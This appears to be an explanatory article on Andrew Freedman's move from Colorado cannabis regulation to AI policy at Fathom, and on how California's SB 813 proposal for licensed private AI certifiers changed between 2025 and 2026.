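# Andrew Freedman and the proposal for independent AI verification organizations

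## From cannabis regulation in Colorado to AI policy, 2014 to 2024

Andrew Freedman is an American lawyer who coordinated Colorado's introduction of legal cannabis and now heads Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. He argues that governments should license private expert bodies, which Fathom calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check the safety of AI systems. California has adopted a voluntary version of this idea in Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). In July, Fathom (2026) welcomed the introduction of a federal counterpart, the FRONTIER Act, which has not passed.

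Part of Freedman's case for the proposal rests on what he saw in Colorado.

### A coordinator for a new market

In November 2012, Colorado voters passed Amendment 64, which legalized recreational cannabis under the state constitution. Governor John Hickenlooper had opposed the amendment, but he had to set up a market that no state had regulated before, for a drug that federal law still banned. In January 2014, he hired Freedman as the state's first director of marijuana coordination.

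Freedman was about thirty and had never visited a cannabis growing facility. After Harvard Law School he had worked on Hickenlooper's first campaign for governor, served as chief of staff to the lieutenant governor, and run a losing ballot campaign to raise taxes for public schools. He protested that he was the wrong person for the job. But the governor wanted "an agnostic" on legalization, Freedman recalled in Boulder Weekly's *The captain of the ship*. Freedman was not entirely neutral, and years later he disclosed that he had voted against Amendment 64 because he wanted another state to go first, although he liked legalization as a national policy, according to Marijuana Moment's *Colorado's Marijuana Legalization Law Is An Example Of 'American Democracy,' Senator Says*.

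Freedman worked from the governor's office, coordinating policy between the departments and the legislature, and he had authority because he spoke for Hickenlooper, according to Governing's 2017 article *For This Pot Guy, States Are His Biggest Customers*. The press called him the marijuana czar, and some later accounts call him the state's top cannabis regulator, although the regulator was the Marijuana Enforcement Division, part of the Department of Revenue. His work included taxes, advertising, pesticides and banking. Businesses selling a federally illegal drug had trouble getting bank accounts. Freedman remembered dispensary owners carrying duffel bags of cash into the revenue department to pay their taxes, according to Westword's *Colorado's First Marijuana Policy Czar Tells Feds to Hurry Up*.

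### The trouble with edibles

The clearest failure of the first year involved edibles, such as cookies, chocolate and gummies containing THC, the intoxicating compound in cannabis. THC takes effect later when eaten than when smoked, so people can easily take a second piece too soon. Tourists and first-time users got little guidance about how much to eat. Children and adults ended up in emergency rooms. A college student visiting from Wyoming jumped out of his hotel room after eating potent cookies, and the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd wrote about badly misjudging her own dose.

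The state then changed the dose and look of the product. Regulators limited THC to 10 milligrams per serving and 100 milligrams per package. Chocolate bars had to come divided into 10-milligram squares, an amount officials considered safe at one sitting, so buyers could count doses by breaking off pieces. Packages had to carry a diamond-shaped THC symbol and a warning to keep the contents away from children. The state also banned gummies shaped like fruit, animals or people because they looked too much like candy.

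The changes were hard on the manufacturers, who had just spent millions of dollars on equipment that they then had to destroy and replace, Freedman said in Westword's *Andrew Freedman on Legalization and His Time as Colorado's Marijuana Czar*. He thought they accepted this because the state had made its decisions in the open from the start. When the first rules failed, officials could call everyone back into the room, and the companies "still felt heard". This is the coordinator's account, and the manufacturers might have described their reaction differently.

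Hickenlooper, by then a US senator, told an interviewer that he wished the state had capped the THC in edibles from the beginning. His regret is fair, since limiting the strength of a dose was not an unusual idea in 2012 and Colorado did it only after people had been hurt.

### Second thoughts and outside verdicts

By 2017 Freedman was calling Colorado "version 1.0" and telling other states what to do better. Much of his advice concerned data. Before legalization, Colorado's schools recorded drug suspensions without specifying the drug. When the state started to separate the figures, about two-thirds of drug suspensions turned out to involve marijuana, but without an earlier figure for comparison, nobody could tell whether legalization had made any difference. Drugged driving arrests were also hard to interpret. Colorado had no statewide standard for drugged driving before legalization, then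 set one at five nanograms of active THC per milliliter of blood and trained its officers to spot impaired drivers. These changes probably increased arrests, whether or not more people were driving impaired. Freedman advised states to spend a year training police and collecting baseline figures before the first sale.

He would also have run public-health campaigns before the shops opened. The state waited to fund them from cannabis tax revenue, which was not available until eight months after legal sales began. He also said officials had not talked enough about social equity.

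It took Freedman most of three years to close a loophole that let patients with a doctor's note grow up to 99 plants at home, outside the rules for licensed businesses. Organized crime used the exemption to grow cannabis for sale in other states. "You can't have a massive unregulated part," Freedman told Westword. Four bills to close the loophole failed before the legislature cut the limit to 12 plants in 2017, with local exemptions.

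Most of the praise for the rollout comes from people close to it. Hickenlooper called Freedman's work "remarkable" and the result a national model, but he had hired Freedman and was responsible for the policy. Colorado's attorney general, Weiser (2020), described a strictly regulated market in which cannabis is "tracked, taxed and tested". According to Freedman's own biography in Newsweek, *Andrew Freedman*, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, named his coordinating role as one reason for the state's success. John Hudak, a Brookings researcher who wrote a book on the history of marijuana policy, became a founding partner of Freedman's consulting firm in 2017, so Brookings is less independent of him than it may appear.

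A man who had helped draft Amendment 64 gave a harsher judgment in 2021. "The outcome of 64 is shameful," he wrote in an essay quoted in the Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing*, which complained of crony capitalism and an industry too cozy with government. The open process that let Colorado repair its edibles rules also gave companies a regular part in rulemaking. His criticism bears on Freedman's later work in AI policy because anyone who proposes a larger role for private bodies in regulation has to explain how to keep them from serving the industry they check.

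### From cannabis consulting to Fathom

With Freedman's support, Hickenlooper asked the legislature to abolish the coordinator's post once the main rules were in place. In January 2017 Freedman opened a consulting firm with Hudak and Lewis Koski, the former head of the Marijuana Enforcement Division. Within five months they had contracts with Florida, Ohio and Los Angeles County. They refused to work for businesses that grew or sold cannabis, a policy Freedman said had cost them about $2.5 million in contracts. By late 2022 Freedman had advised about twenty state and local governments.

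Freedman was closer to some industries than to others. By March 2022 he was executive director of the Coalition for Cannabis Policy, Education, and Regulation (CPEAR), which Marijuana Moment described as "alcohol- and tobacco-backed". Both industries had an obvious interest in how Washington would regulate a rival intoxicant. That November Freedman told a congressional committee that states could not meet their goals for cannabis without federal reform. He also announced a venture capital fund for the cannabis business, according to Glover Law's *Articles + Updates*. According to his biography in CSIS's *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025), he was also a partner at Forbes Tate Partners, a Washington public affairs firm, where he led coalition work in technology and newly regulated sectors.

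Freedman founded Fathom in 2024 with Bri Treece, now its president. He was first its chief strategy officer, and by June 2026 Fathom listed him as chief executive. The organization's funding sources differ from CPEAR's. Fathom's *Scaling Laws* describes it as a tax-exempt charity that is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations.

Freedman described Fathom's beginnings in a July 2025 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. He and his colleagues believed at the start that technology companies had been left to work out technology policy themselves, and that AI would disrupt too much of society for that to continue. They ran polls and met leaders in many fields. He said almost everyone wanted some governance of AI, but few trusted either heavy top-down rules or the companies' own discretion. Looking for an alternative, they came across Gillian Hadfield, a law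 professor and economist at Johns Hopkins University who had argued for years that governments should set safety goals and let licensed private regulators compete over the methods. Dean Ball, a policy writer, also influenced them. Both are now affiliates of Fathom. Freedman also said that Fathom was giving technical groups small grants to try out the work, and that it did not plan to profit from it.

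### What Freedman takes from cannabis

Freedman's clearest lesson from Colorado is that rules have to change as the facts come in. He told Cognitive Revolution that cannabis was "a much simpler policy than AI is ever gonna be", and even there nobody had foreseen the trouble with edibles. Colorado's system worked best when officials could notice such a problem and rewrite the rule. He expects predictions about AI to fail faster, and guardrails that look sensible today may make no sense in six months. He therefore wants independent experts to keep revising the definition of good practice under government oversight.

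Freedman also distrusts how companies respond to fixed requirements. He said they hand a legal minimum to the compliance department, which ticks the boxes while the business unit carries on as before. "I see all ceilings become floors," he said, though he gave no example from cannabis. His talk *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, for the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, drew on cannabis regulation for ways to build political coalitions of unlikely partners.

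In 2017 interviews about cannabis, years before Fathom existed, Freedman said that an industry becomes hard to redirect once investors have sunk capital into one way of doing things, and that it gains lobbying power and expertise as it grows. He also said that governments should admit when they are guessing. A reader might apply these remarks to AI and take the point about industries as a reason to set rules early, but that would go further than Freedman does.

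The comparison has limits, partly because Colorado was regulating a known substance. A laboratory can measure the THC in a gummy, and an inspector can check the figure against the label, but nobody has a comparable unit for a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous advice. The harm from edibles also showed up within months, and the state could withstand it while officials rewrote the rules. Freedman partly agrees. He said some AI failures could be so catastrophic that knowing the developer had followed the rules would be no comfort, and he wanted to handle harms of that size in some other way. In the same interview, Hadfield rejected the idea of AI as a product. She considers it a general-purpose technology and expects it to need different rules in medicine, schools, finance and elsewhere.

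The bigger difficulty is that state officials did the regulating. They wrote the edibles rules, applied the same ones to every manufacturer, specified details as small as the shape of a gummy, and revised the rules quickly. If anything, Colorado is evidence that a public agency can learn from its mistakes without private certifiers. Freedman could answer that officials can understand edibles well enough to regulate them but not frontier AI, and Hadfield does argue that governments lack the information and speed. They may be right, but that argument depends on facts about AI, and the cannabis experience adds little to it.

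Freedman's private precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on household electrical goods. He said that UL grew out of fire inspections at a nineteenth-century world's fair, and that about a hundred years passed before legislators began to write its standards into law. He does not think AI can wait that long. He also would not let certifiers develop without government oversight, because he expects they would end up protecting the AI companies more than the public.

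Freedman's new proposal also conflicts somewhat with his old complaint about home growing. In Colorado he held that a regulated market could not coexist with a large unregulated one. For AI he favored a voluntary scheme, in which a developer that stays out is much like an unlicensed grower. He defended the voluntary approach as a way to begin while there are few certifiers and the government is still working out which results to ask for.

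### The legal position in late 2024

Fathom began its work shortly before the best-known attempt to regulate advanced AI in the United States failed. California's SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was being used in a high-risk setting. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, thought the bill fairly light, but conceded in 2025 that its critics had been at least partly right about the size thresholds, which had quickly become outdated.

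Congress had not passed a general AI safety statute either, so a person injured by an AI system had to rely mainly on the ordinary law of negligence, which is the failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user takes it. To win, the injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty to be careful, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused a real injury. The dispute is usually over the second point. A court compares the company's conduct with the standard of care, which is the level of caution it expects of a reasonable company in the same position.

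In older industries, courts have more to compare a company's conduct with. A drug company can point to approval by the Food and Drug Administration, which a court will take into account, although, as Hadfield stressed, approval does not generally stop a patient from suing. Builders have construction codes, and carmakers have decades of decided cases. AI developers had almost nothing comparable. Nobody could say with confidence which tests a careful developer runs before releasing a model, or how blame divides between the company that trained the model and the one that built a product on it. Negligence is also mostly state law, made by judges one case at a time. State laws have much in common, but Freedman expected hundreds of state judges to reach varying answers about AI.

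The closest thing to a test that Freedman could cite in July 2025 was a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge had just let the case go forward after a motion to dismiss, but had not yet decided whether the company was negligent. Such lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they start after somebody has been hurt. Freedman compared the threat of them to potential energy, because it could push companies toward caution but was still theoretical, and any reckoning might be ten or fifteen years away.

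## The 2025 proposal for licensed private regulators

In the mid-2000s Gillian Hadfield began to doubt that legislatures and courts could keep up with technology and global trade. In her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, she proposed letting markets do part of the regulating. Two years later she applied the idea to AI with Jack Clark, who was then policy director at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They called the arrangement a regulatory market.

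### Where the design came from

Hadfield explains the idea with the example of a factory smokestack. In the oldest kind of regulation, the government tells the factory which scrubber to install. Under a more flexible approach, the government limits the factory's pollution and lets it choose its own equipment. A regulatory market adds independent firms that specialize in meeting the limit. The government licenses these firms, and the factory has to hire one, she told Cognitive Revolution.

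Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, imagined a government setting a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. A private regulator would get a license by showing that its methods achieved that rate. Regulators would then compete for carmakers on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the same public target. Officials would check the results and could suspend or revoke a license. They might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. Companies could choose their regulator, but "they would not have the option of remaining unregulated". Clark and Hadfield also warned that there may be too few customers to keep several regulators in competition if only two or three companies build a certain kind of system, a weakness that matters for the most advanced AI.

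In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark described two shortcomings of existing AI governance. Governments struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements quickly. Industry standards bodies have the technical knowledge but end up making choices about acceptable risk that should belong to elected governments.

Dean Ball (2025) made the case for a voluntary scheme with a legal reward in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. According to 80,000 Hours, he later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. Ball criticized the use of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence. He pointed out that people cheated over the telephone cannot sue the phone company. He argued that AI will have at least as many uses as the telephone, and that no developer could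 pay for everything its customers do with it. He also disliked the idea of judges and juries with no expertise writing the first safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived.

Ball therefore proposed letting developers opt in to certification by a licensed private body in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. But a company would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. Ball had gone further in *Putting Private Governance into Action*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, in which he proposed protecting certified developers from all tort liability in the state.

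Fathom turned the ideas into a bill. Its Ashby Workshops, held in early 2025, gathered more than 180 people from business, government, universities and nonprofits. Freedman writes in *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* that participants worried the debate was too tied to what current models could do, and that they wanted rules that left room to correct mistakes. Several of Fathom's advisers recommended starting with tort law. Freedman combined these ideas in the multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO), which Fathom now calls an IVO.

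It is hard to tell whether Ball or Freedman first thought of offering legal protection in exchange for certification. Their outlines match almost step by step, and Ball thanks Freedman in his paper. Ball also wrote that he had not drafted or reviewed any bill.

### How the March 2025 bill would have worked

State Senator Jerry McNerney filed SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On March 26 he replaced that text with the MRO proposal, which Fathom sponsored. The new version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), differs greatly from the law Newsom signed in 2026.

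Under the March text, a private organization would apply to the state's Attorney General with a plan for auditing AI developers. The announcement from the Office of State Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* described MROs as nonprofits, but the bill let any private entity apply. The plan had to cover certain "high-impact risks":

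- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- malign persuasion
- models acting autonomously or getting out of their developer's systems

Applicants also had to explain how they would receive incident reports from developers, protect whistleblowers and trade secrets, and deal with a developer that stopped complying after certification.

The Attorney General would then decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", which the bill did not define. The decision depended on the applicant's staff, the rigor of its methods, its independence from the AI industry and the part of the market it meant to serve. The Attorney General could not modify a plan, and had to designate at least one MRO. A designation lasted three years, but the Attorney General could revoke it earlier if the plan was misleading, if the MRO systematically ignored its plan or lost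 its independence, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if a system it had certified caused significant harm. To show its independence, the MRO would audit its own board, funding and resources every year and submit the findings.

Clark and Hadfield relied on outcomes set by the government to make private regulation legitimate, but the bill's March text did not require the Attorney General to set any. Each applicant would instead propose its own way of developing measurable standards. Freedman later described certifiers giving the state proof that the cars they certified crashed less often. The bill required annual reports on capabilities, risks and certification results, but not a comparison like this.

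Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The bill allowed MROs to specialize, so the company volunteers for an audit by one that focuses on health products. It gives the MRO its records of known risks, past incidents and repairs. The MRO might also hire a security firm to attack the chatbot in search of weaknesses. If the MRO concludes that the company has taken "heightened care" and followed best practices, it issues a certificate. The bill was unclear about whether the certificate covered the company or the product, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) noted.

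Six months later the company rebuilds the chatbot on a larger model. The bill left each MRO to set technical thresholds in its plan for when an update required a new certificate. This update crosses the threshold, so the new version is reviewed for a new certificate, and it passes. Some weeks after release, it starts telling a few users to take double doses. The company reports the incidents, and the MRO orders a repair. The company puts off the repair until after a product launch, so the MRO decertifies the chatbot.

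A patient injured after that day could sue for negligence in the ordinary way, but one injured the week before would have a much weaker case because the chatbot was still certified, even though the company already knew about the fault.

The outcome is less clear if the Attorney General had revoked the MRO's own designation, because the March text had no provision on what happened to existing certificates. Ball wanted every developer certified by a regulator whose license was revoked to lose its protection immediately, to discourage companies from choosing the most lenient regulator.

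### What a certificate was worth

The reward for certification was an affirmative defense, which is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. A defendant sued over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model or application would win by showing that an MRO had certified it at the time of the injury, even if the injured person could prove negligence. The defense was also open to defendants other than the developer, such as a business that had bought the system. It did not cover claims over other kinds of harm, such as discrimination. For injury and property damage, the only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct.

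Freedman had described a narrower defense in his 2025 paper for Fathom, *Fathom on Private AI Governance*. A company would lose its protection if its conduct was "reckless, deceitful, or grossly negligent". Ball made the same three exceptions. Gross negligence is extreme carelessness, and recklessness usually means knowing about a serious danger and going ahead anyway. A company that saw its chatbot recommend lethal doses in testing, and released it to meet a deadline, would probably be reckless. It would have no defense under Freedman's description, but it could have one under the bill, because it did not mean to hurt anyone. A deceitful company might have no defense under the bill either, since a court might treat deceit as intentional.

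Neither of Freedman's papers explains the difference. In the one about Fathom's research, he endorsed SB 813 and described the reward as "legal clarity", which understates a defense that could end a lawsuit. In April, McNerney agreed to replace that defense with a weaker protection.

### Speed, expertise and tort law

Ball gives some evidence for Freedman's view that AI changes too fast for statutes. Developers update their models almost weekly, and several legal thresholds did not cover new "reasoning" models because legislators had based them on how earlier systems were built. But this is mainly an argument against putting technical details in statutes, since a public agency can also revise its rules, as Colorado's did. The March bill was also less flexible than Freedman's case for it suggested. An MRO had to follow its plan, and the bill had no procedure for changing it during the three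 years. A loosely written plan would leave room for new tests but give the Attorney General less to judge.

Freedman's concern that government lacks expertise also has some basis. Clark and Hadfield reported that the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. They hoped a paying market would draw safety researchers from AI companies to new firms that check those companies.

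The state would still need enough expertise to recognize a good certifier. Hadfield accepts this and says the model is only as good as the government's ability to oversee the private regulators. The March bill gave that job to the Attorney General's office alone. In his paper, Ball preferred a commission that included science officials, and Freedman said in July that the bill probably needed something similar.

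Freedman reasoned that a standard of care defined in California could help shape a national one without Congress, because every state has tort law and a court in one state may look at what courts elsewhere have expected of a careful company. The certifier's standards could plausibly spread this way, since a lawyer in Ohio could offer them as evidence of good practice. But the affirmative defense was part of a California statute, so an Ohio court applying Ohio law would have no duty to honor it.

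The defense could also have slowed the spread of a standard. Tort standards develop when judges decide whether a company was careful enough. If the company had a valid certificate, a California court might never have reached that question, leaving other states no ruling to borrow. Ball expected the idea to spread instead through legislatures copying one another's laws and the same private bodies working in each state.

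Freedman also likes tort law because, he told Cognitive Revolution, it shows where companies expect trouble, since nobody will pay for protection from a lawsuit they never expect to face. That may work well for chatbots that give bad medical advice, but it works less well for biological weapons or models that escape human control, two risks that every MRO plan had to address. The protection would be worth little to a company that thought such events very unlikely or expected that no lawsuit could make up for them.

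### Railway time and the internet

Freedman also argues from history. Before 1883, towns in North America set their clocks by the sun, which produced at least 144 local times. Passengers missed trains, and trains collided increasingly often. The railroad companies agreed on shared time zones in 1883, but the federal government did not write them into law until 1918. His other example is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, in which network designers, operators, vendors and researchers agree on technical rules for the internet. He counts the TCP/IP protocols among its achievements. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department designed them before the IETF existed, and the IETF has since maintained and extended them.

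In both cases, following the common rule was in each participant's interest. A railroad that kept its own time would have confused its passengers and endangered its trains. A manufacturer that ignored TCP/IP would have sold computers that could not reach the internet. Safety rules are different because they burden the company that follows them, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival that skips it. Clark and Hadfield described this race as a "collective action problem that regulation is needed to address" and did not want private regulation of AI to be entirely voluntary.

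The history of the internet may still support a more modest proposal for voluntary AI standards developed in open processes. Mueller and Yoo (2026) recommend such standards in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, based on the record of digital technologies. They call this a "second-best" approach for a world where ideal governance is out of reach.

Medical device auditing is a closer precedent. Hadfield described a group of five countries, including the United States and Canada, that accept an audit by any certifier on a shared list. Quality control costs manufacturers money, just as safety testing costs AI developers money. But passing the audit allows a device maker to sell in all five countries, while an AI developer could sell in California without any certificate.

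SB 813 therefore depended on legal protection to attract companies. Ball considered replacing full protection with a presumption that a certified developer had been careful, which injured people could challenge with evidence, but he expected some companies would then stay out. Stronger protection would attract more developers but leave people injured by their products with less legal recourse. I don't think the railways or the IETF offer any guidance on that choice, since neither had to limit other people's right to sue in order to attract members.

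### Polling and the scholars' letter

Polls conducted in 2024 by Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, found that 65% of voters would trust a public-private coalition to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50% for AI companies and 45% for the federal government. Freedman's paper gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of people asked. He describes the coalition as "made up of AI companies, scholars, and policy experts". An MRO was supposed to be independent of the AI industry, so the voters were judging a different kind of body. He also gives no indication that the pollsters mentioned protection from lawsuits. The polls show some support for shared governance of AI, but they are weak evidence of support for SB 813.

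A group of scholars and researchers endorsed the bill more directly in Fathom's *Open Letter*, calling it "a novel and promising approach" that could encourage innovation and reduce the risk of harm to people and property. A support letter from academics and civil society experts, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, described the framework as both the first of its kind and "built upon proven regulatory models". In July, Hadfield said more cautiously that no industry had yet adopted the full model.

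When the committee took up the bill on April 29, 2025, the listed supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. Fathom had told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified to become MROs, and that it was one of them.

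## Objections and the rewriting of the bill, April 2025 to July 2026

In its April 2025 analysis of SB 813, the California Senate Judiciary Committee accepted that having outside experts check AI developers was "a strong policy aim". It objected mainly to rewarding certified developers with "near total immunity" from claims for injury and property damage. Customers and government buyers would trust a certified product, and that might be reason enough for developers to seek a certificate.

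### The fleet owner and the pedestrian

The committee tested the bill on a hypothetical accident. A developer gets its self-driving software certified and sells it to a company that runs a fleet of vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, whose family wants to sue.

| Defendant | Ordinary negligence law | Affirmative defense (March 2025) | Rebuttable presumption (May 2025) |
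|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet company | Liable if the family proves carelessness, which the known faults make easier | Protected unless its misconduct was intentional | Same as ordinary law |
| Developer | Liable if the family proves careless design or testing | Protected unless its misconduct was intentional | Presumed careful until the family brings evidence against it |

Under the March text, the fleet company would have escaped liability, and the certifier risked losing only its designation. The committee thought the family might be able to sue only the Attorney General, who had designated the certifier. It also noticed that the exception for intentional misconduct gave a fleet owner a reason not to look for faults, since an owner who never looked would be hard to accuse of intent.

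McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts until someone shows evidence against it. The new wording covered only developers, so the fleet company would have lost its protection.

The developer would have kept little legal protection. The family already had to prove carelessness, and it could have overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found to contradict it. A family without such evidence would probably have lost anyway. The certificate might still have helped a developer end a weak case early or impress a jury. No court had to interpret the provision.

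### Immunity and the reason to be careful

Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing companies, told the committee that courts did not need the defense. It said a developer could already cite a certifier's good standards it had followed as evidence of care. If the standards were bad, the group saw no reason injured people should lose their cases because of them.

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), TechEquity and the Children's Advocacy Institute jointly opposed the bill. They gave the hypothetical example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane, in which the certified developer would be safe from lawsuits even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate and the Attorney General was moving against the certifier. The three groups wanted the legislature to drop the liability shield and require AI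 companies to submit to regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must.

Freedman answered this kind of criticism in his July 2025 interview with Cognitive Revolution. He said people naturally think of the injured person and the remedy they have lost, "but the overall goal should be fewer people harmed". If certified products hurt fewer people, he wanted the law to reward the companies that made them. Hadfield added that many injured people never get to court. She wanted an independent body to decide what reasonable care requires when a company releases its product.

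These are reasonable arguments for checking products early, but they do not show that a developer should escape a negligence claim when the checks fail. Freedman and Hadfield were also speaking after the April amendments and defending the presumption. Freedman thought "liability shield" was probably too strong a term for it. Hadfield stressed that injured people could still sue, and contrasted the bill with the law on vaccines, which restricts lawsuits but provides a compensation fund. The March text would have blocked most claims without creating a fund.

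Freedman did want an amendment to exclude catastrophic harms from the scheme.

### Certifiers competing for clients

The Judiciary Committee also feared a race to the bottom. If certifiers compete for business, a developer can hire whichever is easiest to satisfy. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, raised the same worry with Freedman and Hadfield. He had worked in finance shortly before the mortgage crisis and remembered that the industry had captured credit rating agencies so completely that their ratings were "basically worthless".

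Hadfield replied that the government had created the demand for ratings while shielding the agencies from liability and hardly overseeing their work. A regulatory market would include public oversight, and certifiers would have a reason to expose a lax rival because they would want its customers. Freedman proposed that the government inspect certifiers' finances to check that AI companies had not funded them and that they could afford to refuse a certificate. A certifier that has to approve four out of five labs to stay in business "is trouble", he said.

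*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives some idea of how serious the problem can be. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For two years the economists worked with the state regulator on 473 plants, and moved about half of them, picked at random, to a system in which each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

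Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

SB 813 would have let developers choose their certifier, as the Gujarat plants chose their auditors under the old system. The experiment suggests that Freedman's financial checks might not be enough, because a solvent, independently owned auditor can still want to please the next client. It also gives the bill's supporters some encouragement, since private auditors became far more honest when the terms of their work changed. But under the new terms clients no longer chose their auditors, and Hadfield's market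 depends on that choice. The economists introduced several reforms together, so the results do not show whether rechecking and accuracy pay would have worked without random assignment.

AI evaluations would also be harder to recheck than pollution measurements. A second technician can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney, but two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

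*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines the pay of private AI regulators using a model from evolutionary game theory. Companies in the model can develop AI safely or cut corners, and regulators can invest in good detection or save the money. Strategies with high payoffs spread as others copy them.

If the government paid regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they caught, good detection would lead companies to behave safely, and regulators would have no bounties to earn. Regulators would then stop investing in detection, and companies would go back to behaving unsafely. The three researchers recommend always paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behavior they should have caught.

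This is a theoretical result, and it depends on the government finding at least some of the failures the regulators missed. SB 813 had no such payments. Its nearest equivalent was the Attorney General's power to revoke a designation after a certified system caused significant harm, which is a blunt penalty. Hadfield's answer to the rating agency comparison also relies on public oversight, and the March bill provided little. The Judiciary Committee found no provision for monitoring certifiers beyond their self-audits and annual reports.

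### The Attorney General and the sponsor

The California Chamber of Commerce wanted an agency with technical expertise to approve the certifiers, and said the Attorney General's office lacked that expertise. Freedman and Ball already favored a more expert public body, and McNerney later gave the job to a commission. The Chamber also complained that the bill gave no objective criteria for terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm."

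TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked California to use established standards organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both TechNet and the Chamber objected that the bill kept industry out of the certifiers. CITED and its partners, by contrast, thought the bill would "privatize government regulatory authority" with too little direction from the legislature. They also pointed out that the Attorney General apparently had to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough. An amendment giving industry a larger role would therefore have strengthened the consumer groups' objection.

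Supporters answered that the private experts would remain accountable to government. These supporters included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*. Hadfield cited as an example the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees stockbrokers under rules approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

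Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a mostly favorable commentary from a libertarian think tank, cites FINRA as a warning. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA for trying to expel a brokerage without adequate government oversight, and the commentary suggests that AI certifiers with enforcement powers could face similar challenges. The risk was smaller under SB 813, since a developer that lost its certificate could keep selling its product. But FINRA is also a weak precedent for the bill's supporters, because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, whereas the March bill prohibited the Attorney General from modifying a certifier's plan.

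Fathom was in an awkward position as sponsor because the bill might give it official authority and leave it with very few competitors. The Judiciary Committee described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", and CITED's coalition doubted that anyone else in the country could meet the requirements. Freedman said in July 2025 that Fathom did not plan to profit from the work, and its refusal of corporate donations reduces one kind of conflict. But neither is a promise not to apply to become an MRO. The legislature's analyses of January and July 2026 still list Fathom as the sponsor and mention no such promise.

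### From the May text to the Senate vote

The May 1, 2025 version contained the presumption and several other concessions. Certificates would cover particular models and applications instead of companies, a question the March text had left open. The Attorney General would have to set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans and write conflict-of-interest rules, including requirements to disclose board members, donors and income from certification. The office could charge certifiers fees to cover its costs. The disclosure requirements would have made certifiers' conflicts easier to see, but developers would still have chosen their own certifiers.

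The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines the cost of legislation. In an analysis for a hearing on May 12, the committee predicted "potentially significant" costs for the Department of Justice and possible extra costs for the courts, at about $10,500 for each eight-hour day. It thought the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they would otherwise have dropped, even though the presumption favored the defendant. The committee did not vote on the bill until January 22, 2026.

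Fathom's vocabulary had meanwhile changed. A podcast description published by Lawfare on July 29, 2025 refers to "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), and McNerney put the name into the bill on January 5, 2026. The amendments of that day also moved the power to designate certifiers from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The bill text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) bars the commission's eight members from working for AI developers, from owning shares in AI companies except through funds, and from taking a job with an IVO for a year after leaving.

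IVOs would still certify AI systems according to their own plans, but these now had to include supervision after certification. An IVO would watch for new risks when a developer modified its model, order corrections, and withdraw the certificate if the developer did not make them in time. The commission would compare the IVOs' standards and advise state agencies on buying and using AI.

The same amendments removed the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), dated January 23, mentions no protection from lawsuits in its description of the current bill, though it still includes the 2025 estimate of what the presumption would cost the courts.

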